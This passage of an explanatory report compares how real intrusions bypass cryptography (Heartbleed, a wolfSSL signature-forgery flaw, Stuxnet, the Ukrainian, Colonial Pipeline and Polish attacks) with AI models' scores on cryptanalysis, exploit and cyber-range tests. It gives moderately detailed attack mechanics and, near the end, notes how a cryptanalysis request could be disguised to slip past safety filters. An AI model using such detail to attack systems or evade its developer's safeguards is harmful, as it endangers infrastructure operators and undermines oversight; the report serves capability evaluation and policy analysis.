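The two companies' figures differ most on suppliers. Mandiant's 5% covers cases where the attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to enter another. Verizon counts any breach involving a third party, and gets 48%.

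Stolen passwords matter more than the table suggests, because the table records only the first step of each breach. Verizon found that attackers abused login details at some point in 39% of breaches. The share of breaches that began this way fell from 22% the year before, partly because Verizon began listing live deception separately. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

The mix of entry methods also depends on the target. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, software flaws accounted for only 6% of intrusions and voice phishing for 23%, according to SecurityWeek. In voice phishing, a caller can, for example, persuade a help desk to reset an employee's password without knowing anything about the software.

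Attackers who do exploit software flaws often use old ones. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, and that a full repair took a median of 43 days. Among the listed flaws with detectable activity, attackers exploited nearly half almost every day, and about 80% of those had been public since before 2024.

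### What the samples miss

Verizon and Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody noticed. Verizon calls its data a sample of convenience, and warns that it is more likely to include publicly disclosed breaches and less likely to include classified ones. Its margin of error for breaches, under one percentage point, covers chance variation but not this bias. Mandiant sees mostly organisations that called in its investigators, and its percentages exclude cases where they couldn't identify how the attacker got in.

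Those unexplained cases are often the work of patient, skilled groups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intrusions that lasted 393 days on average and involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets attackers return to a network. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the record of how the attacker entered is gone.

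If a government could secretly break cryptography, its attacks would be even harder to count, because decrypting tapped traffic leaves no intrusion to investigate and a login with a computed key looks the same as one with a stolen key. Mandiant's stolen-credentials category typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with valid details, so some of the 9% in that category could in principle be codebreaking.

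Some evidence suggests that even governments often prefer to bypass cryptography rather than break it. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme costing about $250 million a year, part of which went on covertly persuading technology companies to make their products easier to exploit. Snowden said that strong, properly implemented encryption was reliable, but that the NSA often got around it by attacking the devices at either end. But this evidence is old and may not include the agency's best mathematical results.

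Thousands of documented cases show that attackers can get in without breaking cryptography. They are much weaker evidence of how often governments secretly break it. They also date from before AI models began finding new attacks on cryptographic schemes. Attackers tend to take the easiest route, so more of them would break cryptography if doing so became easy.

### Sound mathematics, faulty code

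Some of the software flaws that let attackers in are in the cryptographic code itself. The most famous, Heartbleed, was a mistake in the OpenSSL library, which a large share of websites used to encrypt their connections. Researchers disclosed it in April 2014.

Two computers can check that their encrypted connection is still working by exchanging a "heartbeat". One sends a short piece of text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. If an attacker sent a four-letter word and claimed it was 64,000 letters long, the server returned the word followed by the next 63,996 bytes of its memory. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked, usually without leaving a trace in the server's logs.

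The leaked memory could contain other users' passwords, and sometimes the server's private key. Cloudflare set up a test server and challenged the public to steal its key, and people succeeded within a day. An attacker could recover the key without factoring by searching the leaked data for bytes that, read as a number, divided the RSA public key exactly. Any such number was one of the two secret primes.

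Within days of Heartbleed's disclosure, someone used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Fixing OpenSSL took only a small code change, but websites also had to replace their keys in case someone had already copied them.

A 2026 flaw in wolfSSL, a library common in small devices, let attackers forge certificates. The library used a field the attacker could fill in to select the method for computing the certificate's fingerprint, but used the trusted company's key type to select the method for checking the signature on that fingerprint. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that the code never checked whether the two methods matched. An attacker could name a method for which the library skipped the fingerprint step, and the signature check then treated the empty fingerprint as zero.

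A fingerprint of zero makes forgery easy. The test for this kind of elliptic-curve signature multiplies a fixed point on the curve by a number that depends on the fingerprint, multiplies the company's public key by another number, and adds the results. When the fingerprint is zero, only the multiple of the public key remains. A forger can pick any number, multiply the public key by it, and work backwards to a signature that passes the test. The forger never needs the private key, which is as hard to find as before.

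Nicholas Carlini, one of the two researchers behind the seven-round AES paper, reported the flaw, and wolfSSL released a fixed version on April 8, 2026. The release notes, published by Openwall (2026), list several affected signature methods, including the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, so switching to stronger mathematics would not by itself have prevented the problem. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. As of April 21, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using it.

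Careful review doesn't remove all such mistakes. OpenSSL is one of the most closely examined pieces of software, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some of the flaws OpenSSL's developers fixed in January 2026 dated back to 1998. In June, OpenSSL (2026) announced fixes for another batch. One flaw involved the tag, a short code attached to an encrypted message to reveal tampering. An attacker could alter a message and declare that its tag was only one byte long. A one-byte tag has 256 possible values, compared with 2^128 for a full 16-byte tag, so the attacker would need at most 256 attempts to get the altered message accepted.

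Until users update the affected software, such flaws give an attacker much of what a mathematical break would.

### Four attacks on infrastructure

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program travelled on USB drives and spread through Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. It also installed components with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The attackers had obtained the companies' private signing keys, probably by theft.

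Windows treated this code as legitimate, just as it did Flame's, so an attacker who can steal a signing key doesn't need to break the cryptography.

The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 began months earlier with emails to employees of regional power companies. The attached Microsoft Office documents prompted readers to enable macros, small programs inside the document, which installed malicious software. The attackers collected passwords and used them to enter the control networks through a remote-access connection that required no one-time code. On December 23 they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at around 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The attackers also damaged equipment that relayed commands to the substations, so staff had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

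In 2021, criminals used a single password to get into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, without breaking any cryptography. They logged in to an old remote-access account that the company no longer used but had not closed, and that required no one-time code. The password later turned up in a collection of leaked passwords, so an employee had perhaps used it elsewhere. The criminals encrypted files on the company's business computers, using encryption the company couldn't break, and demanded a ransom. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It stayed closed for five days, and drivers queued for petrol in several states. The company paid the criminals about $4.4 million.

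The most thoroughly documented recent case is the attack on Polish energy sites on December 29, 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Each farm had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. All of these devices accepted logins from the internet without a one-time code, and some had known flaws that had gone unfixed for long periods. Many of the controllers behind them still had their factory passwords.

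The attackers disabled one common type of controller by uploading a damaged copy of its firmware. Newer versions could check the manufacturer's signature on an upload, an obstacle that a codebreaker could have removed. But owners had to turn the check on, and none had. Even if they had, a separate flaw would have let the attackers bypass it.

The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, the attackers had spent months inside the network and copied its database of login details. They then tried to wipe the plant's computers, but security software stopped the wiping program on more than 100 machines.

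A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its staff first blamed a contractor for the fault, and investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct the attack. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers' route began at a wind farm.

| Step | What the attackers did | What could have stopped them |
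|---|---|---|
| Into the wind farm | Got into its gateway from the internet | One-time codes and prompt updates |
| Out of the wind farm | Logged in to a mobile router connected to the grid operator's private network | Blocking access to the router's settings |
| Across the private network | Scanned it and found a controller at the heating plant | Preventing customers' devices from connecting to one another |
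| Into the plant | Logged in to the controller with its factory password | Changing the password |
| To the turbine | Explored for a week, then sent commands to three Siemens controllers | Limiting which machines could reach those controllers |

The commands stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The attackers also set a password on the controllers so that staff couldn't simply restart them. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got the mobile router's password, but nothing suggests that they broke any cryptography mathematically. They sent their own traffic over ordinary encrypted SSH connections.

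Better security helps. The attackers failed to guess the password of the smaller plant's main firewall, for example. But even careful organisations can be attacked without breaking cryptography, because they depend on other people's software. The flaws that Mandiant most often found attackers exploiting in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers had begun using them before the makers released a fix. A customer who installed every update promptly would still have been exposed.

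### Controllers that accept any command

Many industrial controllers carry out commands without checking who sent them, and Modbus, a common language for these controllers, shows why. It dates from 1979, when a controller typically communicated over a cable that never left the site. A Modbus command to change a setting contains the device number, a code for "write one value", the setting number, and the new value, but has no space for a password or signature.

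In January 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands to controllers in the district heating system of Lviv, Ukraine. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The ability to forge signatures would not have helped the attackers, because the controllers accepted unsigned commands.

Engineers have since designed versions of Modbus and similar protocols that check who sent a command. Adopting them often means replacing working equipment, then issuing and renewing keys for every device. Operators also worry that a failed check could lock them out during an emergency. Many plants instead rely on keeping outsiders off the network, which is why the private mobile network in Poland was so useful to the attackers.

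Even when a controller accepts any command, an attacker still has to know which one to send. Switching equipment off is fairly easy, as the attacks in Ukraine and Poland showed. Causing lasting damage usually requires a detailed understanding of the physical process. Stuxnet, for example, checked for particular makes of motor drive running within a particular range of speeds, and did nothing at plants that didn't match. At Natanz it raised the drives' frequency from about 1,064 cycles a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, then returned it to normal. Weeks later it cut the frequency almost to zero for 50 minutes. Other code in the program could replay recordings of normal sensor readings during an attack. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like Iran's.

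Attackers without that knowledge make mistakes. In 2017, a group tried to reprogram the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but an error triggered the shutdown, which led investigators to the intruders. In Poland, the attackers tried to reach one set of motor drives through the wrong network port, and CERT Polska thinks they hadn't studied the network thoroughly enough.

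However, attackers do not always need to understand the process. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline did not need to, because the company itself shut down the pipeline. An attacker might likewise disrupt a town's water utility by locking its office computers, if the managers then no longer trusted the pumps' controls.

None of these attackers is known to have broken a cryptographic scheme mathematically, though several worked for governments that employ cryptanalysts. They needed a way in, the patience to explore, and sometimes an engineer's knowledge of the machinery. An AI model could learn to do all of this without getting better at cryptanalysis. Its failure to break a cipher would therefore not show a developer that it is safe for infrastructure, because the attackers in Ukraine, Poland and the United States did not rely on that ability.

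## Are AI models that are good at cryptanalysis also good at hacking?

Hacking doesn't require cryptanalysis, but models that are good at cryptanalysis may still be more likely than others to be good at hacking. Testing this requires scores for the same models on both skills.

### Five models on two tests

The five models that took CryptanalysisBench, the codebreaking test, have also taken a hacking test called ExploitBench, described in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The score is the share of 16 steps that the model completes. The early steps only involve reaching the flaw and crashing V8, while the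 last is getting V8 to run any code the attacker chooses.

The scores come from Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's technical report on Sonnet 5 covers the three Anthropic models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Both organizations tested Opus 4.8 and got 40% and 38%, so their scores look roughly comparable.

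| Model | First-tier schemes broken, out of 49 | Second-tier schemes broken in any version, out of 142 | ExploitBench steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 38–40% |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 21% |

The five models rank in the same order on second-tier schemes as on ExploitBench, except that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 swap places. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

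Five models are still too few to support a strong conclusion. The middle three have similar scores on both tests, so most of the agreement comes from Mythos 5 ranking first and GLM-5.2 last on both, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The models also aren't independent samples, since three come from one company and probably share much of their training. Mythos 5 is the strongest of the five in general, so the scores could reflect a special link between cryptanalysis and hacking, or just that better models are better at most things.

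Under either explanation, a cryptographic break is evidence of hacking ability if we know nothing else about the model. But if general ability is the full explanation and we already know the model's general ability, the break adds little evidence.

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, come from different companies in different countries, and they are also close in both hacking and cryptanalysis. CAISI combined several hacking tests and found the two models about level. Fluri and colleagues ran both on the first tier of CryptanalysisBench, where GLM-5.2 broke 32 schemes and Opus 4.6 broke 30.

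### Where the scores diverge

Cryptanalysis and hacking ability match much less closely when we compare the models' scores instead of their ranks. Anthropic reports how often four of its models produced a complete exploit for V8 or for flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The Firefox test ran without some of the browser's usual defences.

| Model | First-tier schemes broken, out of 49 | Complete V8 exploits, out of 205 attempts | Complete Firefox exploits, out of 250 attempts |
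|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 | 2 | 22 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 | 132 | 221 |

For these models, the first column is a poor predictor of the other two. Mythos 5 broke only six more schemes than Opus 4.8 but produced 66 times as many V8 exploits. Sonnet 5 broke one more scheme than Opus 4.8 but produced no complete exploits.

Of the models in these results, Sonnet 5 comes closest to being good at cryptanalysis but bad at hacking. It was one of the two models that discovered the attack on SpoC, but it failed in all 455 attempts to take over a browser. This shows that a model can make an original cryptographic discovery while lacking one of the most valuable hacking skills. Sonnet 5 might still be able to carry out an intrusion, because browsers are among the best-defended programs and many intruders need only a stolen password.

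Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on CyberGym, even though its cryptanalysis score was three schemes higher. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model reads a short description of a known software flaw and must write an input that triggers it. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of the tasks, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8.

### Contest results by category

Comparing different models mixes up skill at cryptanalysis with general ability. A better test would compare one model's results on cryptography with its results on other kinds of hacking. Capture-the-flag contests seem ideal for this. Contestants attack deliberately vulnerable systems to recover hidden text, called a flag. The tasks usually include cryptography, web exploitation (attacking websites) and binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program).

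*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collects 150 cryptography tasks from such contests. In one, the contestant sees the same message encrypted twice with RSA, using the same large number but different public exponents, 71 and 101. Each result is the remainder after raising the message to the exponent and dividing by the large number. Since 71 × 37 = 2,627 and 101 × 26 = 2,626, raising the first result to the power 37 and dividing by the second raised to the power 26 leaves the message to the power 1, so the attacker can recover it without factoring the large number. OpenAI's model o3 recognised the mistake and wrote a program to exploit it.

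Seventeen models from 2025 or earlier took the test. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 56% of the contest tasks in up to three attempts each, while human experts averaged 81% on a sample of these tasks. The models did much better on theory, with o3 answering 97.8% of multiple-choice questions about cryptography correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best human expert. In the contest tasks, models could apply well-known attacks but struggled with lattice problems, which need more original mathematics. Mythos's attack on HAWK, a lattice scheme, suggests that this result quickly went out of date.

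AICrypto has no web or binary tasks, so it can't show whether a model is better at cryptography than at those. Cybench has all three kinds, with 16 cryptography tasks among its 40, but it has become too easy. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both got perfect scores on the 35 tasks it ran. These models can therefore do both contest cryptography and contest hacking, but their perfect scores don't show whether they are better at one than the other.

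Even an overall score below 100% can limit how much a model's results on cryptography and other hacking tasks could differ. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a 39-task version of Cybench in July 2026 for *Beyond Success Rate*. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of it, equivalent to failing a little over two tasks. Even if all its failures were in one area, it solved at least 85% of the cryptography tasks and at least 90% of the rest, so it was strong in both. Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% overall, so its cryptography score could have been anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

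Two harder successors to Cybench don't report separate scores for cryptography. CAISI's CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult contest tasks, and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 70.5%. CAISI publishes only this overall figure. ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws, reports results by type of target but has no cryptography category. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Cheng and colleagues note that the improvement covered all three kinds of target: ordinary open-source programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Different kinds of software exploitation therefore seem to improve together, but the results don't show whether cryptography improves with them.

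Contest cryptography also differs from research cryptanalysis because the organisers deliberately include a weakness, which usually resembles a published one. A high score mostly shows that a model can recognise a known mistake and write a program to exploit it, which is close to ordinary hacking.

### Why one improvement might produce both skills

The most direct evidence for a common cause is how models fail. Fluri and colleagues found that the models tested on CryptanalysisBench differ "far more in execution than in analysis". Most of them identify the same weaknesses, and all five broke the same 24 first-tier schemes. Their ranking depends on which can turn a weakness into a working attack. Mythos 5 was the only model to break five other first-tier schemes, and each time it wrote its own specialised linear algebra instead of using a general-purpose solver.

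ExploitBench separates models in much the same way. Every model that Cheng and colleagues compared could reach or trigger the flaws in V8, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's barrier around a web page's data. In both tests, spotting the weakness is the easier part. Better models do well because they can follow a long technical plan, write unusual code and work out why that code fails.

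Persistence probably contributes too, although the evidence is mixed. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 75 second-tier schemes instead of 61. If each version of a scheme is counted separately, 57 failures became successes. In about 49 of those, the shorter run had already found the weakness, which suggests that extra effort helps a model that is already close to a solution. For the signature scheme MQDSS, the shorter run found only an attack that needed 45 hours of processor time, while the longer one found a method that was almost instant. On ExploitBench, by contrast, telling Sonnet 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average only from 3.96 steps to 4.18.

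The two skills may also come from the same training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and programming. Cryptanalysis and exploitation both rely on these subjects, so training on them could improve both skills without anyone intending it. Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill probably comes from general improvements. It makes a similar statement about a later model, Opus 5. *It was in the system card*, a blog post on Opus 5's test results, reports that the model produced complete Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check Anthropic's explanations.

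Wider studies of AI tests also support the idea of a common cause. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single number for each model, which psychologists call a general factor, can summarise most of the results. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed scores from about 80 language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that one number per model accounted for roughly 80% of the variation. But in a 2023 study of 29 models and 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three numbers per model, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

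Neither study included cryptanalysis or hacking, and both used models that are now obsolete. They also compared very small models with very large ones, which makes a general factor look stronger because a model a hundred times larger will usually do better at everything. That is little help in comparing two leading models of similar size.

CAISI builds a general factor into its method. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the odds of success depend on the difference between them. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten, so a model with a 50% chance at a task would rise to about 91%. CAISI calculates one score for overall ability and another for hacking. GLM-5.2 matches a model from December 2025 on overall ability and one from February 2026 on hacking. These results are consistent with a strong general factor but can't prove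 that one exists, because CAISI assumes that a single number is enough to describe ability in each area.

### Why the skills might separate

CAISI's separate scores for mathematics and hacking show that a model can be excellent at school mathematics and mediocre at exploiting software. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and Opus 4.8 got 97.1%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as much as Opus 4.8. Part of this contrast arises because nearly every leading model now gets almost full marks on these mathematics problems, and a gap might appear on harder ones.

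Hacking also involves several skills. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it, and an attacker starting from nothing needs to do both. Models can also be better at some kinds of hacking than others. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, which tests contest hacking (71% against 66%), but much worse on ExploitBench, which tests browser exploitation (41% against 57%). Performance on cryptanalysis and on a full intrusion could differ even more, since an intrusion may also involve deceiving employees and navigating an unfamiliar network.

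A system built only for mathematics could be good at cryptanalysis but unable to hack. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It outputs only proof steps, so it cannot send an email or a command to a server. AlphaProof is not known to have broken a cryptographic scheme, and the published breaks of 2026 came from general models. But the central idea of the HAWK attack is a statement about matrices and lattices that someone could express in Lean, so a future version of AlphaProof might find a similar idea and still be unable to hack.

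### How much a break should change the estimate

A cryptographic break is evidence that an AI system can carry out intrusions to the extent that the break is more likely if the system can than if it can't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system can carry out intrusions by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

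Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company's unreleased system can hack. The company then factors a record-breaking number with a standard factoring program. The program would have worked equally well whether or not the system could hack, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 20%.

Now suppose that the unreleased system is a general AI model and finds a new weakness in a cryptographic scheme by itself. If the chance of finding one is 0.3 for a model that can carry out intrusions and 0.03 for a model that can't, the ratio is 10. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 can carry out intrusions, and 60 of those find a weakness, as do 24 of the other 800. So 60 of the 84 successful models, or about 71%, can carry out intrusions.

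The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Situation | Odds before | Chance of a break with and without intrusion skill | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 to 4 | 0.3 and 0.03 | 71% |
| People supplied much of the idea | 1 to 4 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 43% |
| The developer trained the model mainly for mathematics | 1 to 4 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 33% |
| Intrusion skill is very rare among such models | 1 to 99 | 0.3 and 0.03 | 9% |
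| The model tried and found nothing | 1 to 4 | 0.7 and 0.97 (chance of no break) | 15% |

If a model fails to find a cryptographic break, the estimated probability that it can carry out intrusions falls only from 20% to 15%, because most models that can carry out intrusions would also fail. The failure should therefore give a developer little reassurance.

The scores in CryptanalysisBench suggest that the ratio depends heavily on the scheme. When all five models break a scheme, a sixth model's success is almost no evidence of hacking skill, because weak and strong hackers alike would probably break it. The ratio is probably higher for a scheme that only Mythos 5 can break. SpoC falls somewhere in between. The attack was new, but Sonnet 5 also found it, so the chance that a model with limited hacking skill makes such a discovery may be higher than 0.03.

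Some of the first-tier successes came from exploiting bugs in the sample code, which takes hacking skill, so they may be better evidence of hacking ability than a purely algebraic attack would be. Because CryptanalysisBench counts these exploits as successes, the correlation between the two tests is partly a result of its scoring.

Breaking a cryptographic scheme adds less evidence of a model's hacking skill when that skill has already been tested directly. Suppose exploit tests have already raised the probability that a model can carry out full intrusions to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Among models with equally good exploit scores, those that can carry out full intrusions might be only 1.5 times as likely to produce a break as those that can't. A break would then raise the odds to 28.5 to 1, or about 97%. The update should be about this small for Mythos, whose exploits were public before its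 cryptanalysis.

### The pause in cryptography research

If the same improvements make models better at both cryptanalysis and hacking, developers may struggle to hold back one without the other. In late 2026 the three leading US companies began trying to hold back cryptanalysis, at least in their own research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work in this area has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. News of OpenAI's pause appeared on November 30.

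Reuters's sources said the companies stopped at the NSA's request. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has pushed back on such reports. In a statement that Tangermann quotes, it denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was working with the companies on defence. That denial does not rule out a request for a pause in this one field.

The NSA is also weighing lasting restrictions. People doing sensitive codebreaking work at AI companies might need a government security clearance, and the agency might see important findings first. Companies might also have to limit their commercial customers' use of AI models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA has shared these proposals with the companies but had not adopted them as of December 7.

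The pause stops the companies' researchers from using models to attack ciphers, but it doesn't remove the models' abilities. The HAWK attack didn't need a lattice expert to direct it, so a determined outsider with access to a similar model might get similar results.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that the pause cannot hold for long, because better models make codebreaking easier along with everything else, and the effort companies put into cracking encryption was always tiny compared with the effort they put into better models. The first-tier scores fit this argument. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine schemes, and it often named the right attack but couldn't write the code. Sonnet 5, two versions later, broke 37.

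Mowshowitz thinks a pause at the three companies would gain between a few months and two years, depending on how far behind other developers are. The cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts Chinese models with downloadable weights six to nine months behind, while Mowshowitz guesses about a year. CAISI's comparisons suggest a shorter gap for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and matched US models released four to six months earlier. Its successor, GLM-5.3, may be closer still in some areas. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. But CyberGym measures how well a model triggers known software flaws, so a model could catch up on it while staying behind in cryptanalysis.

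During a pause, the leading companies also don't know which schemes their models could break, so they can't warn the people who rely on those schemes. Models keep improving in the meantime, and Mowshowitz warns that many schemes might be broken quickly once somebody resumes the work. Carter worries that foreign developers would make the discoveries first and wouldn't disclose them.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser also opposes slowing legitimate research, arguing that this will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement and add that people trust cryptographic schemes because the schemes have survived repeated attempts to break them. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that anyone designing a new scheme has to look for attacks on it, and that those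 attacks may also work on older schemes. A ban on attack research would therefore slow the development of replacements.

The argument for a delay is that defenders are already switching to post-quantum encryption. If its share of requests to Cloudflare's network kept rising at the past year's pace, it would pass 80% in another year. A weakness in elliptic curves discovered then would expose much less newly recorded traffic than one discovered now. A delay might also help with the weaknesses that the companies have already found. If Valsorda is right that the attack is barely practical, further research could make it cheap enough for criminals, and thieves could steal the results from a company's computers. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is worthwhile if the consequences of a break would be bad enough.

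The benefit is smaller for signatures, because replacing them will take much longer than a one- or two-year delay. Goldwasser's objection is therefore stronger for signatures than for web encryption, where even one year would make a noticeable difference.

Neither side's argument depends on hacking skill. The pause also does little to limit that skill, because the companies are still training general models and nothing in the reported proposals would stop those models from getting better at exploiting browsers.

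### What safeguards can separate

Developers can also leave a skill in the model and block requests to use it. Anthropic runs separate programs that read the traffic to and from Sonnet 5. By default, these programs block exploit development but allow searches for software flaws, because defenders often do such searches. With these safeguards on, Sonnet 5's scores on CyberGym and the Firefox test fell to zero.

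Safeguards can also block cryptanalysis. They stopped Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and the team had access to Mythos 5 only through colleagues at Anthropic. A company could in principle block either hacking or cryptanalysis for a customer and allow the other, even if a single general ability produces both.

Safeguards complicate comparisons between models, because a refusal looks like a failure in the score. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Cybench, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of them. The two models scored 88% and 91% on a separate test that involves investigating records of past attacks. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and repairing software flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 55%, and 75% in a second run that apparently used the access Anthropic gives to vetted security professionals. A ranking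 based on public versions of the newest models could therefore mostly reflect how cautious each company is.

Requests for cryptanalysis may be harder to block than requests for exploits. A request to attack Chrome has to involve Chrome's code, which a filter can recognise. But someone could present the HAWK problem as a question about whether two lattices have the same shape, without mentioning signatures or keys. A filter strict enough to block this might also block mathematicians who study lattices for other reasons.

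Filters of this kind work only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters. GLM-5.2's weights are public, and it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

Safeguards and research pauses also affect what outsiders can infer when no break is reported. In the example above, a model's failed attempt to find a weakness was slight evidence that it was not a capable hacker. If the developer has prevented anyone from trying, the absence of a break is not evidence either way.

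## What can general AI models do against networks and infrastructure?

Testers don't have to infer a model's hacking ability from its cryptanalysis. They can put the model on a practice network, called a cyber range, and see how far it gets. A cyber range runs ordinary software on simulated machines, and its designers plant weaknesses that lead from one machine to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs two of the best-documented ranges.

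### A simulated company network

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four zones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to take full control of it without human help. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

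AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Reported | Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Stalled after about step 11 |
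| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Finished no attempts, averaging 16 steps |

Small gains in reliability at each step compound over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model that finished 3 attempts in 10 would get each step right about 96% of the time, and one that finished 6 in 10 would do so about 98% of the time. But the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be due to luck, since each had only ten attempts.

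The attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far than the others. The strongest models cost more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so 100 million tokens would cost at least $800 before any discounts. That is probably still less than a company would pay an expert for 20 hours.

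The Last Ones is easier than a real company network mainly because it has no defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The range also leaves out most of the first two stages of an intrusion, because the model doesn't have to choose a target or get in.

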